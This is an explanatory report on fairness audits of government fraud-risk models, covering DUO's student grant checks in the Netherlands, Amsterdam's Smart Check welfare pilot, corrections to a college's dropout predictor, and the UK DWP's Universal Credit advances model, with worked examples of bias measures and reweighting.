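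The totals also show how a formula without ethnicity could treat ethnic groups differently. In 2014, 63% of students in lower vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Students with a non-European background also tended to be older, and the formula gave older students fewer points, but this only partly offset the effects of education level and distance.

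The 0.9 for 2019 doesn't show that the formula was unbiased, because it combines two opposite effects. Many students born outside Europe had no parental address on record, so the formula put them in a separate category for unknown risk. Children of non-European migrants usually did have a parental address on record, and they were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories. The population had also changed, since by then new grants went only to vocational students.

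### Did the checks find more misuse?

DUO could have defended its selection as Northpointe defended COMPAS. The 2014 counts imply that inspectors found misuse in about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the others. By that measure, only the other students had reason to complain, because DUO visited them on weaker grounds.

Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. That can explain the number, but not why a larger share of visits to these students led to a finding. Checking a group more often would usually lower that share, as investigators run out of the most suspicious cases. Perhaps misuse really was more common in this group, the signs that staff looked for identified it more accurately there, or inspectors and neighbours were more inclined to conclude that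 these students lived elsewhere. The outcome label records what DUO decided after a visit, and courts overturned at least one in four of the decisions that students challenged in court. The random samples were too small to settle the question.

The 3.0 in the last row of the table is less affected by this problem. It resembles a ratio of false positive rates, except that it divides by all grant recipients instead of only those entitled to the grant. Because overall misuse was below 4%, this difference is probably minor. The ratio still depends on the inspectors' findings, and if they wrongly accused more students in one group, the true gap would be larger.

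Under European law, an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Catching misuse is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about whether the profiling was appropriate and necessary. The weak evidence for the criteria counted against DUO. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that type of education had not been a justified criterion. He added that Dutch equal treatment law doesn't cover distinctions by type of education as such. Amnesty International (2024) went further and called the profiling discrimination by socioeconomic status as well as by race.

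### A search for groups that nobody has named

Most organisations can't ask a statistics office to link their records. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the DUO case to test a free, open-source tool for auditors who have no data on group membership. The tool searches for groups of similar people whom a system treats unusually. A human then has to work out who is in those groups.

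1. **Choose a measure of bias.** The researchers gave each student a 1 if the formula rated them high risk and a 0 if not. They would have needed outcomes to measure wrongful flags, and DUO had outcomes only for the 3,179 students it had selected.
2. **Split the students into clusters.** The tool starts with everyone in one cluster. At each round it takes the cluster in which the measure varies most and divides it in two. For a yes-or-no measure, variation is greatest when half of the cluster is flagged, and zero when everyone or nobody is. The split itself uses a method called k-modes, which puts each student with the group whose most common characteristics match theirs best. The tool stops when further splits would make clusters too small.
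3. **Hold some data back.** The tool builds the clusters from 80% of the students. It then assigns the other 20% to whichever cluster they most resemble, and uses only those students to test for differences. A search for the most unusual group will always find one, even in random data, and a test on the same data would mistake luck for a pattern.
4. **Compare each cluster with everyone else.** For a yes-or-no measure, the researchers used a chi-square test, a standard test of statistical significance.
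5. **Correct for the number of tests.** With 20 clusters and the usual 5% limit, an auditor should expect one false alarm on average from a system that treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a limit of 0.25%.

The last three steps are mostly the researchers' additions to an earlier method, which had no clear procedure for testing its clusters. In their simulations, the combination of holding data back and correcting for multiple tests prevented the tool from reporting differences that weren't there.

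The study covered 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. The main analysis grouped the 214,599 students from 2014 whose risk was known into three clusters, based on type of education, age and distance. The researchers then used the official totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
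|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in risk rating were significant at the 0.1% level. The cluster that the formula flagged most also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background, so the tool helped locate the bias without using data on origin.

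### What the clusters missed

This was an easy test because the researchers gave the tool the same three characteristics that the formula used. The tool was bound to find groups that the formula treated differently, since any risk score flags some kinds of people more than others, and with this many students the differences were almost certain to be statistically significant. An auditor could have learned much the same by reading the formula's weights. The tool should be more useful for a secret model with dozens of inputs, where nobody can see which combinations matter, but the DUO study doesn't test that.

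The clusters also understate the disparity. Among students whose risk was known, the formula rated about 37% of those with a non-European background as high risk and about 16% of everyone else, a ratio of 2.3. (The ratio of 2.0 given earlier is lower mainly because it includes students of unknown risk.) An auditor who had only the cluster table and assumed that the formula treated both groups alike within each cluster would calculate a ratio of about 1.5. Averaging over tens of thousands of students conceals differences within a cluster, and a small minority spread evenly across clusters wouldn't show up at all.

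The cluster boundaries also depend on the settings. In an earlier run, described in Algorithm Audit's addendum, the most flagged cluster had 27,196 students, all in upper vocational education. It left out the lower vocational levels, which had both the highest weight in the formula and the largest share of students with a non-European background.

The larger problem is that the researchers tested only the formula, although the manual step did more harm. An auditor could use the tool on that step by choosing "selected for a check" as the measure. But staff also looked at names, relatives and living space, and the tool's clusters can reveal only patterns related to characteristics in the data.

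Holstege and colleagues say that the tool can't establish discrimination and that experts have to interpret what it finds. Without the official totals, someone would have had to recognise that vocational students living near their parents often come from migrant families. They would then have to decide whether the difference in treatment was justified, which is a legal and moral question. Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which distributes the tool, so it would be useful for outsiders to test it on a less transparent system.

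### Guessing race from a name and an address

Lenders in the United States generally can't ask applicants their race unless the loan is a mortgage, so regulators examining car loans have estimated it from surnames and addresses. A version of this method that Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 starts with census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group, then adjusts the odds using the racial makeup of the neighbourhood.

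Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 60:40 to 120:40, a probability of 75%. The auditor can then count the applicant as three-quarters Black and one-quarter white when comparing approval rates, without having to label anyone.

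Unlike clustering, this method can measure a gap between named groups. But it can get the size of the gap wrong, especially if the decision depends on where people live, as DUO's did. Algorithm Audit's objection to postcode averages also applies, since students aren't typical of their neighbours. In Europe, estimating a person's ethnicity may also count as handling sensitive data, which the law restricts. Where a statistics office is willing to link the records, its totals are better than the results of either method. Missing data is a milder problem in New York's compulsory bias audits, where some applicants report their race and others don't.

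### Apology, repayment and random checks

The government stopped DUO from using the formula in June 2023, as soon as the journalists published their findings, and told it to choose students at random. Random selection is fairer but finds much less misuse. In 2014 DUO found misuse in 39% of the students selected with the formula and the manual step, and in fewer than 4% of those in the random sample. Random selection also doesn't fix poor home visits or unreliable neighbours, though according to Cursor the ministry says every visit since June 2023 has been evaluated.

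In March 2024 the minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination. He relied on PwC's report because the official totals didn't arrive until two months later. Between 2012 and 2022 DUO made about 26,800 home visits and treated almost 10,000 students as fraudsters, according to *Motie van de leden Ergin en Beckerman* (Ergin and Beckerman, 2024), a parliamentary motion asking for personal letters of apology.

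That November the government set aside €61 million to repay all of the roughly 10,000 people whom DUO had fined and made to return part of their grant since 2012, as Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports. The total included €14 million for running the scheme. Students didn't have to show that they had lived at their registered address to be repaid. DUO warned them that repayment might take several years because it had to calculate each amount individually (Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*, 2025). In April 2026 the government set aside another €80 million to compensate students who had gone through the checks and home visits, with up to €2,000 each (Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*).

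Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism cited DUO in June 2026 when it advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services. Ending such profiling at DUO would have removed the formula but not the instructions staff followed when choosing whom to visit.

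## Amsterdam's Smart Check: recommended practice tested in a live pilot

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for risk of fraud. The city later told reporters that it had never run the part of its code that tested whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. Amsterdam tried to do better with a similar model, Smart Check. Before using it, the city consulted experts and welfare recipients, chose a type of model that staff could inspect, limited it to 15 variables, and tested it for bias. The city found bias against foreign nationals and corrected it. In 2023 it tried the model on real applications, found bias in the opposite direction, and ended the project.

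### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam built its model with the consultancy Accenture. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 highest-ranked of its 30,000 recipients. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through records requests. It got the training data because the city had accidentally left it in the source code of a file of charts.

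To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. The model flagged 1.25 times as many people when everyone was a woman. The same comparison between poor and good Dutch gave a ratio of 2.2. The city didn't release the outcomes of its investigations, so the journalists couldn't tell how many of the extra flags were wrong.

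Rotterdam's record is slightly better than the unused test suggests. The city says it suspended the model in 2021 because it had found bias through other internal assessments and failed to remove it. By then the city had used the model for four years, although its own evaluation had found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random.

### A model that staff could inspect

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to select whom to investigate instead, flagging fewer people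 but finding more mistakes among them. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that gives an applicant points for each variable separately. Training produces a curve for each variable, showing how many points each possible value adds or subtracts. The curves start flat, and the training program repeatedly cycles through the variables one at a time, adjusting each curve slightly to reduce the remaining errors. To score an applicant, the model adds up the points and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Some versions also give points for pairs of variables.

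Suppose, as an invented example, that an applicant starts at −0.2, gets 0.5 for having received benefits before, −0.3 for assets, 0.4 for the number of addresses on file, and nothing for the other variables. The total is 0.4, which the standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^−0.4), turns into a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications above 0.56, so this one would go to an investigator. Without the points for addresses, the score would be 0.50 and the model wouldn't flag it. Staff could break down a real score in the same way. Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so its scores couldn't be broken down so simply.

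Inspecting a model's curves isn't enough to tell whether it is fair. Staff could see that a long list of addresses added points, but not whether foreign nationals tended to have longer lists. The developers had excluded gender, nationality and age and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, but they needed data on demographic groups to find out whether that had worked.

The city also took a lot of advice, and its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. It had written its own guide, *The Fairness Handbook*, in 2022, as Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology notes in *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

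In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

### Learning from past investigations

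The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could pick up any bias in caseworkers' earlier decisions. The label recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports.

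That difference matters for the threshold. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation, but only 10% of new applications do. If the model is well calibrated on the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in that data. The odds are nine times lower among new applications, at 56 to 396, or a probability of about 12%. A threshold that seems to select applications more likely than not to deserve investigation would then send investigators many that don't.

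### The first test, and the choice of a fairness measure

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreign nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

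The city compared groups by their false positive share, which is the number of wrong flags divided by everyone in the group. Unlike the false positive rate, it includes people who did deserve investigation in the denominator. Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Foreign nationals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
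| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | 1.1 |

As with COMPAS, one group fared worse on errors and the other on precision. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it rejected precision as too focused on efficiency.

That was a defensible choice, but it made the bias look smaller than the false positive rate did. The figures imply that 60% of the foreign nationals and 47% of the Dutch nationals deserved investigation, so a smaller share of the foreign nationals could be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered their false positive share to 13.7%, matching that of Dutch nationals, a foreign national who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch national.

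The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before replacing staff with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### How reweighting works

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Errors on all past cases normally count equally in training, but reweighting makes some count more. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) explains that an error on a case with a weight of 3 counts three times as much, and traces the technique to 2009 work by Calders and colleagues.

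Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases, and caseworkers judged half of them worth investigating. The rate was 60% for the 400 people with a non-Western nationality and 43% for the 600 others. For each group and judgment, a common formula sets the weight by taking the number of cases there would be if both groups had the same rate and dividing it by the actual number.

| Group and caseworkers' judgement | Actual cases | Cases at equal rates | Weight |
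|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

After weighting, both groups have a rate of 50%, so a variable that helped the model only as a proxy for nationality no longer helps. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four categories in the same directions, though it may have used a different formula. It needed people's nationality to calculate the weights, but not to score new applicants.

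Reweighting makes sense if caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group. But if that group did make more mistakes, reweighting removes a real difference from the training data. No one can tell which is true from the past cases alone. Equalising how often each group has the label also doesn't guarantee that the model will wrongly flag members of each group equally often, so the city still had to check whether the correction had worked.

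Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, the measure the city used. But the gap in precision grew, and men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had widened, which the city hadn't tested for.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a correction for nationality might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. An auditor can keep dividing people into smaller groups, but the groups soon become too small to test.

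The city's internal tests also showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its public entry on the national algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*).

### What happened in the pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. The city says the pilot began in April 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. When the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third employee decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged.

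| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First version of the model, in testing | Foreign (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and the share of correct flags barely changed. The threshold was probably too low, as one would expect given the large share of cases worth investigating in the training data. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

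The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or new applicants may have differed from the people in the training data. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often. By a standard significance test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 times in 100. If the model wrongly flagged more people overall and the gap were still 22%, chance would be a less likely explanation.

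*Slimme Check* (2024), on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" seems fair for so small a pilot. But the claim of fewer false positives conflicts with the journalists' finding that the model flagged more people at about the same precision, which means more wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports has published the counts behind its analysis, so its account is easier to check.

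The pilot's design made this dispute hard to settle. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could compare it only with their earlier work on other applicants. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and compared the two methods over the same months. The register entry also doesn't mention fully investigating a random sample of unflagged applications, as in Sweden. Without one, the city would not have counted mistakes that both the model and the staff missed.

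The journalists' audit also had limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. This is a promising way to audit a system without seeing personal data, and the journalists knew of no earlier use of it (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*). But auditors have to trust the system's owner to run the tests properly. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new totals differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were similar.

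### A successful test or a bad idea

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had seen it as a way to find out whether the model worked, without committing to keep it. By that standard, it succeeded. After about 1,600 applications, the city found a problem that its earlier tests had missed and stopped the pilot. Rotterdam took four years to reach the same point. De Koning and others on the team wanted another 12 months of testing, but he accepted that the city couldn't say "definitely" that the model wasn't discriminating.

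De Zwart thought no amount of testing could have rescued the project. He told Pulitzer Center that the city had used every tool for responsible AI and still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". He objected to using past behaviour to judge people's future behaviour, which he thinks nobody can predict. Before the city stopped the pilot, he also advised it that the model's benefits weren't clear enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

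Amnesty International takes a similar view of government risk profiling in general. In June 2026 it called for a ban, as van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026). The article also notes that there is little evidence such profiling works.

The objection to profiling doesn't depend on the pilot's results, so a fairer model wouldn't answer it. But stopping the pilot didn't end unequal treatment, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds that hard to accept, because many of de Zwart's concerns apply to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the existing process discriminates, and adds that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

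Weerts is somewhere in between. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she said that fairness measures can show how large a difference is, but not whether there is a good reason for it. She also criticised corrections that simply require equal numbers, because a model can meet such a requirement in countless ways, many unrelated to the reason for wanting equality. She thinks profiling should be possible in some cases if an organisation does it really well, but that preventing fraud in the first place may be more sensible given the expense.

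### Corrections without access to the model

Amsterdam could reweight its data because it had built the model itself. An organisation that buys a scoring model, as is common in hiring, usually can't retrain it and can only adjust its output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

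The college uses a commercial system to predict which new students won't complete their programme on time, so that advisers can offer them help. The researchers couldn't experiment on that system, so they built a replica and trained it on half of the records. They then treated the replica as if they couldn't inspect or retrain it. They set up the corrections with a quarter of the records and tested them on the remaining 42,138 students.

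Flagged students get help, so missing a student who goes on to struggle is the more serious error. Before any correction, the replica missed 56% of the struggling women and 41% of the struggling men. It flagged few students who would have succeeded. The table shows three corrections that had some of the largest effects.

| Correction and group | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
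|---|---|---|
| Reverse predictions judged to be biased: women | 56% → 84% | 3% → 0.2% |
| Reverse predictions judged to be biased: men | 41% → 73% | 7% → 0.5% |
| Favour the smaller group: international students | 56% → 77% | 2% → 1% |
| Favour the smaller group: domestic students | 44% → 44% | 8% → 8% |
| Flag about half of each group: women | 56% → 12% | 3% → 41% |
| Flag about half of each group: men | 41% → 12% | 7% → 37% |

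The first correction aimed to make successful women and men equally likely to avoid a flag. It nearly succeeded, but by removing about two-thirds of all flags. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions it changed were for students who later struggled and would no longer appear on an adviser's list. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, meaning a dashboard measure improves while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse.

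The second correction helped the wrong group because it treated whichever group was smaller, in this case international students, as disadvantaged. The replica already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and about four in five of those students went on to struggle. Another correction made the same mistake and widened the gap in predicted success rates slightly more, mostly by flagging more domestic students. When the researchers set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, it cut the original gap nearly in half but missed more struggling domestic students.

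The third correction found most of the struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students. The researchers calculate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would then have 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. However, the researchers had adapted this method themselves and chose the 50% target. A target of 15% or 20% would have kept the lists manageable, so the result isn't evidence against equal flag rates in general. Two of the remaining corrections barely changed either kind of error. One set a single new threshold for everyone, and the other recalibrated each group separately but changed at most 23 predictions.

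The researchers don't know whether the replica's predictions match those of the college's real system, so the exact percentages may not apply even at that college. They also built the assumption that the smaller group is disadvantaged into their own versions of the two methods, and another programmer might have chosen differently. This is still a useful warning for buyers, who may never learn that a correction contains such an assumption. The outcome label is also crude because it counts students who transferred to another college as failures. The researchers had no data on race, disability or which students had already received help, and the test data included only 42 students of unknown or non-binary gender, too few for firm conclusions about that group.

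## The UK benefits agency's fraud score: evidence after deployment

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a fraud model about two years before the earliest fairness results that outsiders have seen, whereas Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias before using it on real applications. The DWP model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. These advances are loans for people who need money before their first payment. By the department's figures, the model flags requests from foreign nationals more than twice as often as requests from British nationals. The department still defends the model, mainly by pointing out that staff make every final decision.

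### How the results came out

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) traces the model to a 2020 report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. In the first 18 months of online applications for advances, there were about 100,000 suspected false claims, worth £98 million to £147 million. The department responded with several new controls, including a model trained on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, who approves or refuses the payment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* dates the model's first use to 2021-22, while the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives May 2022.

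The auditors warned that such tools could unfairly target particular claimants, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee took up the concern. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, promised the committee that analysts who didn't run the system would oversee the fairness work. He also said the next annual accounts would include analyses fit to publish, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*. The published accounts stated only that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on customers". In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, called this weak compliance.

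The charity then obtained the 11-page internal analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department carried it out in February 2024. The analysis covered age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for all four. It left out race, sex, sexual orientation and religion. Officials had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell, for example, which age groups the model treated worse. Although the department had no results for the untested characteristics, it had no immediate concerns about them either, because the same safeguards applied to everyone. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project described the approach as "hurt first, fix later".

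Other requests led to less disclosure. In July 2024 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the department could withhold further details of its models to avoid hindering crime prevention. The ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) also records that the department had released some information late. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee asked the department to share the 2024 results. The department did so in a private briefing in June and published a new assessment in July.

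### What the department measured

That assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is an internal study of requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The department chose the measures and published ratios without the counts behind them, so outsiders can check its reasoning but cannot recalculate the ratios. The first column of ratios below compares how often the model flagged each group, and the second compares precision. The study counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refused the advance.

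| Group | Compared with | Selection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

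People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests, and they are unusual claimants, such as pensioners who qualify through a partner. But their ratio gives a rough upper limit on the share of requests the model flags, which the department has withheld. The model can't flag more than 100% of any group, so a ratio of 49 means it flagged at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44. The other age ratios then put the overall share at no more than about 4%.

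The department considers a result good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, because a group with more fraud should get more flags and more correct ones. This rule gives strange results here. Flags on couples were correct only a quarter as often as flags on single people, so there was much less reason to check couples. They still pass the rule because the model also flagged them slightly less often. Non-UK nationals fail it even though flags on them were correct about as often as flags on UK nationals, which was Northpointe's standard for COMPAS.

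If the model flags foreign nationals 2.27 times as often and its flags are equally likely to be correct, it also sends them for needless checks about 2.3 times as often. Amsterdam chose the rate of needless checks as its measure. People aged 55 to 65 fared badly on both the accuracy of flags and the rate of needless checks, since they received 2.8 times as many flags and each was little more than half as likely to be correct.

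According to the National Audit Office, age is the only protected characteristic that the model uses, because it can affect the size of the advance. That doesn't explain its use for the older groups well, since the basic rate of Universal Credit changes at 25 and not again at 55. The department conceded that the model wasn't working as well as expected for some ages and promised to retrain it. In April 2026 Trendall understood that an effectiveness assessment later that year would include details of the retraining. The permanent secretary, the department's top official, wrote to MPs about that assessment in July (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

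The assessment describes nationality as a characteristic that the Equality Act 2010 mentions but doesn't protect. This is misleading, because section 9 of the Act defines race as including nationality. The gap between UK and non-UK nationals therefore concerns a protected characteristic.

The department's only data on sex, ethnicity and other remaining characteristics come from an optional questionnaire. It won't analyse a characteristic unless at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so. This caution is reasonable because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But the Dutch student grants agency was able to complete an analysis by ethnicity once the national statistics office linked the records. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

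### Savings, costs and a doubtful comparison

The model saved an estimated £4.4 million in the three years to March 2025. The permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, told MPs that staff had refused about 7,000 of the requests it flagged, a saving of about £630 each. The department can't say what the model cost, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analytics. UKAuthority puts the budget for all advanced analytics at around £70 million over three years. People outside the department, and possibly those inside it, therefore can't tell whether the model has saved more than it cost.

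The department also credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in this type of fraud. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of Schofield's letter, gives estimates of this fraud of £20 million to £85 million for 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024-25. Those ranges overlap so much that the fraud may not have fallen at all. If it did, the model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year were a small part of the change. The letter says that the wider improvements in controls prevented far more fraud. The model may also deter some fraudsters from applying, but nobody has measured that.

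The strongest claim for the model is that it finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random control sample, but it is unclear how that sample was made up. The department says it combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the ratio could hardly exceed 2. For example, if staff refused 20% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, they would refuse 10% of the mixed sample, making the model twice as effective. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would lower the ratio further. A ratio of 2.9 would be possible if the department instead sampled the same fraction of each type or reweighted the results, because the sample would then represent all requests.

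On that reading, most flags are probably wrong. The top of the range for fraud and error, £60 million, is 7.5% of the £0.8 billion the department paid in advances. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of the flags from a model 2.9 times better than chance would be correct. This is only a rough guide, because the range covers money already paid, not requests. The department has the real figure and could publish it.

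The department could also use the low-risk sample to estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group, much as journalists used the Swedish random sample to compare mistakes by women and men. It has published no such estimate. Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

### What a human decision can fix

The Swedish agency also argued that selection does no harm because a person makes the decision. The British department has a better defence because it has tried to stop the score from influencing its caseworkers. According to its transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, caseworkers don't see the score, aren't told that the model referred the request, and receive some control cases. By contrast, staff at the Dutch student grants agency worked from a list ranked by risk.

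Foxglove, a legal campaign group, investigated a DWP fraud algorithm for three years with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, intending to challenge it in court. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that the score does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review, and the case has ended. Foxglove doesn't name the algorithm, so it may not be the advances model, but the group describes the same safeguards of hidden scores and a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. The conclusion relies heavily on what the department told Foxglove. It still deserves some weight, because Foxglove had hoped to sue and had little reason to be generous to the department.

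But hiding the score from caseworkers affects only what happens after selection, because the score still helps decide whose requests they review. Even if caseworkers were perfectly fair and approved every honest request from a foreign national, foreign nationals would still go through more than twice as many needless reviews.

Caseworkers may also treat any referral as suspicious, whether or not they can see a score. How far the control cases prevent this depends on how many there are, which the department hasn't made clear. The National Audit Office also says that review results are fed back to the model as training data. If staff refuse some groups too readily, perhaps because those claimants struggle to produce documents, the model can learn to flag them more often, and its measured precision will still look good.

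Evidence from other systems doesn't settle how much staff defer to scores. Wisconsin judges often seem to depart from COMPAS, while the Swedish agency warned of staff following a system uncritically. Staff could see the system's output in both cases, so these are a limited guide to what British caseworkers do without seeing it. Computer Weekly asked the DWP whether it had assessed automation bias, the tendency to trust what a computer recommends, and got no reply before publication.

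Being flagged by the advances model seems to do only modest harm in itself to most people. The department pauses the payment until a caseworker responds, and the claimant may have to find more evidence. Among flagged requests that staff approved, the median delay was one day, while requests that no fraud control had stopped were typically paid the same day. A day can matter to someone with no money for food, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. It also excludes honest claimants whom staff wrongly refused.

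### What outside bodies could check

The National Audit Office has much better access to the department than a charity does. Its 2025 report describes the model and repeats the department's fairness results, with no sign that the auditors recalculated them. The report adds that extra evidence requests burden the groups that the model flags too often, a problem that the department plays down in its assessment.

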